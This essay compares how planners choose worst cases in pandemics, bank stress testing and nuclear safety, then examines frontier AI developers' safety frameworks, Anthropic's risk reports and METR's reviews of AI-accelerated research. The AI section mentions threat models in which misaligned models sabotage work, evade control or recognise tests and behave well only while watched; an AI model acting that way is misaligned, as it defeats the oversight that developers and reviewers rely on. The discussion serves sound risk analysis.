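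Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that caution about catastrophes is also justified because people underestimate how much a very large but unlikely loss matters, and because sometimes nobody can estimate its probability.

The British vaccine contracts show how planners can be cautious without committing themselves fully. A new influenza vaccine takes four to six months to produce, so a government that waited for reliable data might have received its doses after the pandemic had peaked. Ordering early avoided that risk, and the break clause in Baxter's contract limited the cost of ordering too much. Hine recommended more flexible contracts. Planners can more safely start from a severe scenario when they can cancel or scale down the precautions it leads them to take.

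In the London Review of Books, Waldron mainly criticizes Sunstein for giving too little attention to who suffers the harm and who pays to prevent it. Sunstein tends to measure a loss by how much people would pay to avoid it. A poor person cannot pay $100,000 to remove a 10% chance of dying, so this method can value that person's life at less than $1 million. Sunstein discusses such problems, but Waldron thinks he sets them aside too quickly. The criticism is a further reason to choose a severe worst case when the people choosing it would not bear the losses, as at a bank that expects a rescue, but it does not show how severe that worst case should be.

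### Judging a worst case after the event

A fair judgement starts by comparing how often worst cases were exceeded with the odds that planners stated in advance. Planners can state odds for one-off emergencies as well as for floods. If British officials had said in July 2009 that there was a 1-in-20 chance of more than 65,000 deaths, a single pandemic could not have shown whether they were right. But if they gave the same odds of exceeding the worst case for 60 unrelated emergencies that then happened, about three should exceed it. If the odds were right, the chance that none would is less than 5%, so that result would suggest that the officials habitually exaggerated.

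A fair judgment also depends on what planners knew at the time and what they could have found out. Hine's terms of reference required her to judge the response by the knowledge available at each stage. In July 2009 nobody could count the mild infections, which makes a high figure easier to defend. But officials did not need better data to see that they were combining several pessimistic assumptions. Hine suggested studying whether blood tests across the population could measure severity earlier in a future pandemic. TEPCO, by contrast, had already calculated that a tsunami could flood its plant.

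Finally, a plan should help even when the event differs from the scenario. The British planners of 2007 were thinking mainly of bird flu. They expected a pandemic to begin in South East Asia, the Middle East or Africa, and hoped for two to four weeks' warning. Swine flu emerged in Mexico, and Britain confirmed its first cases four days after scientists discovered the virus there and in the United States. The plan still helped, because the government had stockpiled antiviral drugs and signed vaccine contracts that manufacturers could adapt to a new strain. The later influenza strategy that Hallett criticised helped far less against Covid-19. Both plans allowed for more deaths than either pandemic caused, but the drugs and vaccine contracts suited a new influenza virus far better than a coronavirus.

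## Methods that look beyond the chosen worst case

Planners cannot tell in advance which of their scenarios will prove too mild. Economists, regulators and engineers have developed several methods that depend less on choosing the right scenario. Some help planners look for dangers that nobody has thought of, and others limit the damage when an event is worse than the plan assumed.

### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

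A tester who picks a stress scenario for a bank by hand may miss one that is just as plausible and much more harmful. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes a systematic search instead. The tester sets a limit on how implausible a scenario may be, and a computer looks for the scenario with the largest loss within that limit.

They measure implausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between a scenario and the average, adjusted for correlations. If two factors usually rise together, a scenario in which both rise is closer to the average than one in which they move apart. For two factors *x* and *y*, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of *ρ*, the distance is

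√((*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *ρ*²))

Suppose *x* is a rise in unemployment and *y* is a fall in house prices, both measured in standard deviations. Their correlation is 0.5, and the bank loses 3*x* + *y* million pounds.

| Scenario | *x* | *y* | Distance | Loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unemployment changes | 3 | 0 | 3.46 | 9 |
| House prices fall as much as they usually would | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
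| Worst scenario at distance 3 | 2.91 | 2.08 | 3 | 10.8 |

The top-row scenario is milder than the others, and it is also less plausible because unemployment rarely rises that much while house prices stay at their average. Breuer and colleagues showed that a tester who fixes some factors gets the most plausible scenario by setting the rest to their expected values given the fixed ones. Doing this recovers most of the missing loss in this example. The exact maximum loss is the distance multiplied by the standard deviation of the loss, or 3√13.

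The difference was far larger in their own illustration, which used an invented set of loans worth €1 million. They compared a 3% fall in economic output with the worst scenario at the same distance, 5.42. Without stress, the bank would expect to earn about €16,000.

| Loans | Expected profit if output falls 3% | Expected profit in the worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss francs, riskier borrowers | €15,950 | −€98,101 |
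| Swiss francs, safer borrowers | €15,870 | −€95,591 |
| Euros, riskier borrowers | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Euros, safer borrowers | €15,811 | €15,626 |

The recession seemed almost harmless to a bank with loans in francs, but a sharp rise in the franc would increase what borrowers owed in euros, and many would default. The bank's result would be worse than expected by about 11% of the value of the loans, while regulators required capital of 8%.

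A tester can still limit the search too tightly. When Breuer and colleagues searched up to distance 4, the worst case for the safer borrowers' franc loans was a weaker franc, and the bank still earned €13,859. Extending the search to distance 6 changed the worst case to a stronger franc and a loss of €135,203, so a bank that stopped at 4 would have protected itself against the wrong movement.

### What the search takes from past data

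Earlier versions of the search set the limit by probability, so the result depended on how finely the tester divided up the risks. In an example from Breuer and colleagues, two testers study the same bonds at the same 95% limit. One uses 150 risk factors, while the other uses 310 and finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. Limiting the distance instead avoids this problem.

However, the odds that correspond to a given distance depend on the factors' distribution. If the factors in the two-factor example follow a normal distribution, the loss has about a 1-in-740 chance of exceeding £10.8 million. With the same standard deviations and correlation, the chance is about 1 in 145 under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed alternative.

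The tester also has to estimate those standard deviations and correlations from past data. A three-standard-deviation shock to British growth is 1.8 percentage points when estimated from 1998 to 2007 figures, but 8.1 points when estimated from figures since 1857. Even a thorough search based on the calm decade would have examined only mild recessions. If correlations approach one in a crisis, as Haldane warned, the maximum loss in the two-factor example rises from £10.8 million to £12 million.

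*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) addresses the shortage of extreme data. It uses large-deviations theory, the mathematics of how very rare events happen, to generate plausible scenarios more severe than any in the record. Any such extrapolation has to assume that the pattern in the observed extremes continues at greater severity.

Breuer and colleagues showed that a search can find scenarios with much larger losses than one picked by hand. They used invented loans, so they could not show that a real bank would have made better decisions.

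### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, the tester starts with a loss that would ruin the institution and asks what could cause it. Suppose the bank in the two-factor example fails if it loses £12 million. The nearest scenario that produces this loss has *x* at 3.2 and *y* at 2.3, at a distance of 12/√13, or about 3.3. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes the dominant mathematical approach similarly, as finding the most likely combination of factors given an extreme loss.

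A tester who stopped at distance 3 would report that the bank survives. The reverse test also shows that the bank fails only slightly further out, so managers can judge whether that margin is enough. But the margin depends on the loss model. If the model understates every loss by a fifth, the true distance to failure is about 2.7. Under a normal distribution, that makes the chance of failure about 1 in 260 instead of 1 in 2,300.

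The Financial Services Authority proposed reverse stress tests for British banks during the financial crisis, and Haldane supported the idea in his 2009 speech. The rule took effect for banks and insurers in December 2010. It required a firm to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable, assess how likely they were, and reduce the risk if the firm found it unacceptably high. The text appears in *Reverse stress testing* (2010), part of the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which now supervises British banks.

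The regulator defined failure as the point when the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business. This may happen well before the firm runs out of capital. The definition would fit Silicon Valley Bank, which failed after a run by its depositors.

The Financial Services Authority's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) describes how firms carried out reverse stress tests. They began with a wide range of scenarios and eliminated the less relevant and less plausible ones. They then described the scenarios that would still cause failure after managers had used every available remedy, and considered what new remedies they could prepare.

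Reverse stress testing keeps some of the weakness of ordinary stress testing, because the people running the test still decide what is plausible. Firms could rank scenarios by likelihood without estimating any probabilities, and they did not have to document the ones they dismissed. In early 2007 most bankers would have dismissed a 3-percentage-point gap in interbank interest rates as implausible, and a reverse stress test would not have stopped them.

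The Financial Services Authority said it would not use the results to set capital requirements directly, although it might raise them for a firm that revealed broader management failings. It planned to compare firms' submissions to find shared dangers, such as many firms relying on the same supplier. The guidance came out only four months after the rule took effect, too early to show whether firms had changed their plans. Firms covered by the rule must still test their business plans to failure, according to the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023).

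### The European Central Bank's reverse test

ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes a test in which each of 110 banks had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would reduce its main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. The banks could not assume any new government support.

About a quarter of the banks' scenarios included a conflict in the Middle East, and others involved the war in Ukraine, trade between China and the United States, or tensions over Taiwan. Some banks needed much larger economic shocks than others to lose the same amount of capital. ECB Banking Supervision notes that a bank might need an extreme shock because it is safe, or because its model is not sensitive enough to shocks. An ordinary stress test would have shown a small loss in either case, and might have reassured the bank's supervisors.

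The test also showed that banks were optimistic about what would happen after the loss. Several reported no meaningful strain on their cash reserves despite losing a large amount of capital. Many planned the same remedies: 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 40% would sell loans or other assets, and 22% would raise new capital. Any one bank might manage to carry out these plans, but many would struggle to do so at the same time.

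This is good evidence that a reverse test can reveal weaknesses in banks' models and plans. It is too early to say whether the banks will correct them. Supervisors will raise the weaknesses with each bank, and serious ones could lead to higher capital requirements.

Supervisors also set the 3-point target themselves instead of asking the banks to find their breaking points. They chose that figure because it was somewhat larger than the typical loss in European banking crises over the previous 15 to 20 years, so the size of the loss still came from a short record. Banks could choose a larger target, and about a fifth did.

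Til Schuermann, an economist who writes about stress tests, argues in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that reverse tests force people to be more creative. He considers them less useful for deciding how much capital a bank needs, because the tester chooses the size of the loss at the start.

### Thousands of scenarios

Testers with enough computing power can generate a huge number of scenarios and then pick out the harmful ones. In *Enhancing financial stability*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik summarise a method they published in 2024. They built on a model of the euro area's economies and banks, drew thousands of combinations of shocks from distributions estimated from past data, and calculated the banks' capital under each combination. They then selected the 10% of scenarios with the worst results after three years.

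The choice of worst scenarios depended on whether the aim was to protect the banks' capital or their ability to keep lending. Falling asset prices were a major danger to capital but mattered less for lending, which was more sensitive to interest rates. A supervisor who looked only at capital might therefore miss a scenario in which the banks survive but businesses cannot borrow.

Aikman and colleagues compared their results with the official European test of 2023, which used one adverse scenario. That test put most large banks under enough stress, but for some smaller banks it was milder than the bad outcomes that the simulations produced. Several authorities set the official scenario by consensus, and Aikman and colleagues write that adjustments to make countries more comparable often make it less severe.

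The method can show which banks' risks a single scenario understates, but it is less reliable for extremes. The worst 10% of simulated scenarios should include many that are only moderately bad. The simulations also give a chance of under 1% that the banking system's capital ratio would fall 1.5 points below regulatory thresholds within a year. That figure is only as reliable as the model's treatment of rare events, which is based on the same limited history as other estimates.

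A simpler approach is to use a few contrasting scenarios. Schuermann recommends three to five for banks. Hallett similarly asked for a range of scenarios for pandemics. Schuermann would average the two worst results for each bank. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 2 points in a recession, 3 in a market crash and 7 when interest rates rise, its result is a fall of 5 points, compared with 2 if the supervisor had tested only the recession.

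Supervisors may hesitate to try unfamiliar scenarios when the results affect capital requirements. The Bank of England introduced exploratory scenarios in 2015 to avoid this problem, and the Federal Reserve later adopted the idea. These tests do not set capital requirements, so officials can choose bolder scenarios, but they also have to decide for themselves whether to act on the results.

### Sensitivity tables

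In his essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Aikman proposes that supervisors rely less on a single pass-or-fail result. Banks would report how their capital and cash respond to a range of separate shocks, such as successive falls in commercial property prices or a disruption in funding markets. Supervisors could then see where losses begin to grow quickly, and could question each figure more easily than the outcome of one long, complicated scenario.

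A table of this kind can mislead if it changes only one thing at a time. Suppose a bank has £8 million of capital and £100 million of bonds that it plans to hold until the borrowers repay. Bond prices fall by 5% for each percentage point that interest rates rise, but the bank books a loss only if it has to sell.

| Rise in interest rates | Loss with no withdrawals | Loss if depositors withdraw £20 million | Loss if depositors withdraw £40 million |
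|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 2 points | £0 | £2.2 million | £4.4 million |
| 4 points | £0 | £5 million | £10 million |

The top row and the first column of losses contain only zeros. A supervisor who tested interest rates and withdrawals separately would conclude that neither could hurt the bank, although together they can destroy it. Breuer and colleagues found a milder version of this in the riskier franc loans they studied. In the worst scenario at distance 4, the separate effects of the exchange rate, interest rates and economic output explained only about two-thirds of the loss, and the rest came from their interaction.

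Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten factors with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, so a supervisor must choose which to include or use a computer search to find the dangerous ones. Aikman argues persuasively that these tables would be more informative than a pass mark, but he gives no example in which they changed a supervisor's decision.

### Preparing for the standard to be exceeded

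Better scenarios still leave some events outside the plan. Since the Fukushima accident, nuclear regulators have required plants to prepare for accidents beyond the design basis, even when nobody can say exactly what would cause them.

The IAEA's 2012 design requirements call these accidents "design extension conditions". They include combinations of failures that leave a plant without its normal safeguards, as well as accidents in which the fuel melts. New plants need ways to prevent such accidents or limit the release of radioactive material. Engineers can use realistic assumptions for these accidents, instead of the deliberately cautious ones they normally use within the design basis.

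In 2011 and 2012, European regulators ran what they also called stress tests on existing nuclear plants. Operators had to work out how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before a cliff-edge effect occurred. They also had to assume that the plant had lost its power supply or its cooling, whatever the cause. This approach would have been useful at Fukushima. TEPCO spent years questioning the source of a possible tsunami, but it could have planned for a total loss of power without settling that question.

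After the tests, European plants added mobile generators and pumps, and many improved their protection against floods. French regulators also required a "hardened core" of essential equipment that could survive events well beyond the design basis.

In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing their alternating-current power and their normal source of cooling water at the same time. If that happens, operators first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries, then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally bring in more equipment from elsewhere. The plans have to cover every reactor at a site, because one event can disable them all.

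Portable equipment is attractive when the hazard has a heavy tail. Suppose water overtops a plant's wall once in 1,000 years on average and causes a meltdown every time. If portable equipment prevents half of these meltdowns, the risk falls to 1 in 2,000 a year. Engineers would have to make the wall 59% higher to get the same reduction, assuming water heights follow a Pareto distribution with *α* = 1.5. The higher wall would also not protect the plant from an earthquake or a fire.

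The equipment helps only if workers can reach and connect it in time, which the flooded switchboards at Fukushima made almost impossible. Emergencies can also repeat. The National Research Council describes how the Higashidori plant in northern Japan lost all outside power in the March 2011 earthquake and again in an aftershock on 7 April. Its emergency generators worked both times, but a plant that had used up its spare fuel or damaged its portable equipment in the first emergency could have been in trouble.

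The reforms changed what plants had to own and practise, which is stronger evidence of an effect than a new scenario in a report. Their effect on the risk of a meltdown is harder to judge, because it depends on how people and equipment perform in conditions that an exercise cannot fully reproduce.

### Dates and triggers for revision

An institution also needs a way to correct a standard that has fallen behind the evidence. If reviews happen on fixed dates, nobody has to prove there is a problem before looking for one. The best evidence for scheduled reviews comes from the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frame and colleagues showed, with hindsight, that regularly re-estimating the model would have made its forecasts much more accurate, though the regulator would still have had to act on them.

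A scheduled review can examine the wrong thing, like the one that extended the life of Fukushima's oldest reactor, or lead to no action, like the 1979 revision of the standard hurricane for New Orleans. A useful schedule therefore needs a deadline for deciding what to change as well as one for updating the estimate.

Some evidence should prompt a review before the next scheduled date. A regulator could reopen a standard automatically after a certain number of bad years, but extreme events are too rare to give much warning. Suppose floods of every size have become three times as frequent as engineers believe, and that each year is independent.

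| What triggers a review within ten years | Chance of a false alarm if the estimates are right | Chance of a review if floods are three times as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Two years with a flood above the 100-year level | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Four years with a flood above the 10-year level | 1.3% | 35% |

Engineers who count the smaller floods are ten times as likely to notice the change, but they get a few more false alarms and still miss the change about two times in three. The method assumes that small and large floods become more frequent together, which may not be true if they have different causes.

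A new estimate can trigger a review before any disaster happens. If Japan had required a review whenever a calculated tsunami exceeded the height in a plant's licence, TEPCO's figure of 5.7 m would have triggered one at Fukushima in 2002. Operators would also have to report such estimates promptly, which TEPCO did not do with its higher estimates, and take the temporary measures that the IAEA recommends.

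The Fukushima case supports using this kind of trigger but did not test one. The closest example of a successful review is the French one after the Blayais flood.

### Testers who are independent of the tested

Someone still has to run the search, judge which failures are plausible and decide whether a trigger applies. Schuermann writes that banks tend to be more optimistic than supervisors about their ability to withstand shocks. He wants banks and supervisors to test the same banks at the same time, each using their own models. A bank knows its own business better, but a supervisor can compare it with other banks. Haldane similarly argued for common scenarios set by the authorities, which would let supervisors compare banks' models as well as their results.

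The European Central Bank's reverse test shows why an outside view matters. A single bank could reasonably expect to sell assets in a crisis, but only a supervisor with all the submissions could see that 40% of the banks planned to sell.

There is also some evidence that supervisors' tests change decisions when the results are binding. Schuermann calculates that US banks had $486 billion of common equity at the end of 2006 and $2.1 trillion of comparable capital at the end of 2024. After inflation, their capital nearly tripled, while their assets grew by a little over half. He believes stress testing was the biggest cause of the increase in capital. But other capital rules also became stricter over the same period, so the figures don't show how much of the increase the tests caused. More capital also protects a bank against many dangers its supervisors never thought to test.

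A supervisor is independent of the bank it tests but has a stake in how its own past supervision looks. An outside body such as the IMF avoids that conflict but usually has less detailed data. The uneven comparison between the IMF's 2020 test and the Bank of England's does not show which kind of tester is more accurate.

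## How frontier AI developers set their worst cases

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, choose their own worst cases and judge their own models against them. Banks did much the same before supervisors began setting common scenarios, and AI developers have similar reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. Because developers have no record of past AI catastrophes to replay or extend, they list ways a model could contribute to a disaster and assess how close their models are to making each one possible.

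### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. For each kind of harm, the developer usually describes a capability threshold (an ability that would make a model dangerous) and the safeguards it plans to have once a model reaches that threshold.

The company that makes the Claude models sets out its framework in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds:

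- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19.
- A misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
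- A model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic promises one every three to six months. Its staff describe each threat model, meaning who or what could cause harm and by what steps. They set out what the models can do, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

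Some definitions already limit the worst case. For new weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, because it focuses on realistic teams. For automated research, its tests cover only AI research, although the threshold also mentions energy, robotics and weapons. Anthropic chose AI research because the field suits its models' strengths, is easier to assess, and could quickly lead to the other dangers. It is sensible to measure AI research first, but the tests could miss a model that was unusually good at something else.

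Anthropic also changed what it promises to do about a bad result. Before February 2026, it committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. That may be true, but the change means that identifying a severe worst case no longer commits Anthropic to safeguards strong enough to meet it.

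### The harms on each list

Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The table compares Anthropic's July version with 2025 versions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Those three companies may have changed their lists since.

| Harm | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
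|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misaligned models | Yes | Under study | Exploratory | No |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | No | Yes | No |

Only chemical and biological weapons are on all four lists. A developer may still work on a harm that its framework omits, and Anthropic notes that its usage policy and other research deal with further risks. But an omitted harm may get none of the thresholds, regular tests and published ratings that listed harms get.

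Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks is the most surprising. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report did not include cyber risk among its core threat models. Yet in the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models because of cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

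### What counts as plausible

British risk planners had a numerical cut-off for likelihood, but AI developers mostly rely on judgement. Meta's 2025 framework had the most explicit test. For a catastrophic outcome to count, Meta's staff had to identify a causal pathway to it and describe at least one threat scenario along it that they could simulate. The outcome also had to be impossible to bring about by existing means, and either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI's 2025 framework used similar criteria and also required the risk to be measurable.

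These tests are useful because a developer cannot prepare for every AI disaster that someone can imagine. If testers can simulate a scenario, they can also measure the result, which lets outsiders dispute it.

But a pathway that nobody has worked out yet fails the test, however dangerous it is. An AI developer could test many versions of a danger it understands and never try another kind, as TEPCO did with its tsunami simulations. Requiring the harm to be immediate or irreversible also leaves out damage that builds up slowly, such as the loss of the human skills needed to check what AI systems do.

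Meta also reserved its top risk level, at which it would stop development, for models that would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios. If existing tools give a group a 1% chance of carrying out an attack and a new model raises this to 5%, the model has made the attack five times as likely but has not uniquely enabled it. Meta had a lower level for models that gave significant help, which it would not release but could continue developing.

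### Catastrophe in law

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control.

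| Source of the definition | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | No number | No number |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses California's definition in separate documents. The phrase can therefore refer to an accident with 51 victims or to the end of civilisation. A developer that rates catastrophic risk as low in Anthropic's sense has not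 shown that it is low under California's definition.

SB 53 also limits the worst case by requiring that the harm come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit a million separate frauds of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets no casualty figure. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. For each risk, they write scenarios, define measurable levels of danger, and decide which level is acceptable.

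The Code also requires a safety margin, which none of the definitions in the table includes. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that work less well than expected, and errors in earlier assessments of the same kind. This addresses several of the faults that made bank and flood estimates too mild. But developers choose the size of the margin, so its usefulness depends on how honestly they estimate their own errors and on whether the EU's AI Office challenges them.

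### Beyond the threshold

A casualty threshold sets the minimum size of a catastrophe but doesn't indicate how much worse one could be. If deaths from AI incidents follow a Pareto distribution, the share of incidents above California's 50-person threshold that far exceed it depends on the distribution's shape parameter, *α*.

| Deaths exceed | Share of incidents above 50 deaths, if *α* = 1.5 | Share if *α* = 0.62 |
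|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 17 |
| 5 million | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 1,260 |

The lower *α* is Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for large epidemics. Nobody knows the right figure for AI, or even whether a Pareto curve fits. The example shows that two AI models could be equally likely to cause an incident that meets the legal definition of catastrophic, while one is thousands of times as likely as the other to kill millions.

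This matters less if the threshold only determines which companies must file a report. It matters much more when a developer weighs a model's risks against its benefits or decides how much to spend on safeguards, because both decisions depend on the size of the possible loss.

### The February 2026 case on automated research

Anthropic's reports on automated research illustrate these limits. The danger is that AI models could take over AI research and improve their successors much faster than people can make them safe. Anthropic did consider how far the harm could extend in its February 2026 risk report, writing that the stakes could be a multiple of those in any of its other threat models and that its staff had no agreed estimate of the likelihood.

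It nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophe as "very low". Its short argument was that impacts of this size were plausible once AI could automate nearly everything human researchers do, and that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in the report, was far from that point.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software engineering problems | Solved about 21 on average |
| Tests of improving machine-learning code | At or near the top score on most tasks |
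| Tests of doing AI research independently | 0.613, above the 0.6 mark for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher |
| Trend in the models' overall performance | Roughly steady progress, with low confidence |

Two of the tests no longer helped much. One was almost too easy for the model, and on the other the model scored too high for Anthropic to rule out the ability in question. The argument therefore relied more on the staff survey and general judgement. Two weeks before adopting its new policy, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged this difficulty, writing that ruling out an older research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

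In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether, with better tools, the model had more than a 50% chance of becoming a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been zero out of 16. If Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, zero yes answers would be compatible with up to 17% of its technical staff answering yes, at the 95% confidence level.

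The same people estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive. This did not mean that Anthropic's research was moving twice as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four spent writing code and six waiting for training runs. Writing the code twice as fast cuts the project to eight weeks, which is only 25% faster. Still, the estimates were a sign that AI could speed up research long before it replaced researchers.

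### METR's first review

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report in May. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

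That gap is a clear example of a worst case that was too narrow. Anthropic's staff had asked whether the most extreme version of the danger was near, found that it was not, and treated that answer as covering milder versions too. The company's policy already had a threshold for a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The February report included one line of evidence about that threshold, but its main argument did not depend on it.

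METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The February rating was therefore probably right, but Anthropic had not given enough evidence for it.

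METR also wrote an updated review that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and its main criticisms stayed the same. The claims under review applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview, so even a correct rating can go out of date before its review is finished.

### The August ratings

Anthropic's next report, published in August, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, says that Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction because the best tests had become too easy. The commentary treats this rating as unchanged, although the summary rating in February was "very low".

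The commentary also describes a retrospective downgrade for known chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Its earlier assessment had relied on protection that was partly missing, much as British planners had relied on a SARS plan that the government could not find.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued its case on misalignment much more fully than its case on the other dangers. It divided the misalignment case into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Another was that the threat modelling itself was sufficient.

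Splitting the argument this way makes it easier to check, but one cause could undermine several claims at once, just as one flood disabled several safeguards at Fukushima. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well in every test and avoid suspicion elsewhere. Anthropic listed this awareness among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

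Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was now assessing acceleration as well as full automation, which filled the gap METR had pointed out in May.

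### Just below a factor of two

The figure of two mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Because AI progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a year of normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, and a year at double the rate to an 81-fold increase.

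METR read an unredacted version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. It also thought the public report understated the acceleration. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that factor gives about a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold.

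The public statement that the factor was below two was technically accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a further remark from the private report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

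Anthropic had some grounds for its wording. It thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. The fault was in leaving out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was, because readers need both to judge a worst case.

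### How fast Anthropic was moving by October

METR published a broader study on the same day. From August to October, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but they did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

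The estimate could be well off in either direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that it got 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR gave these polls little weight. In the ten-week project above, writing code 12 times as fast would still leave more than six weeks of work.

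Outsiders found it hard to check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other laboratories.

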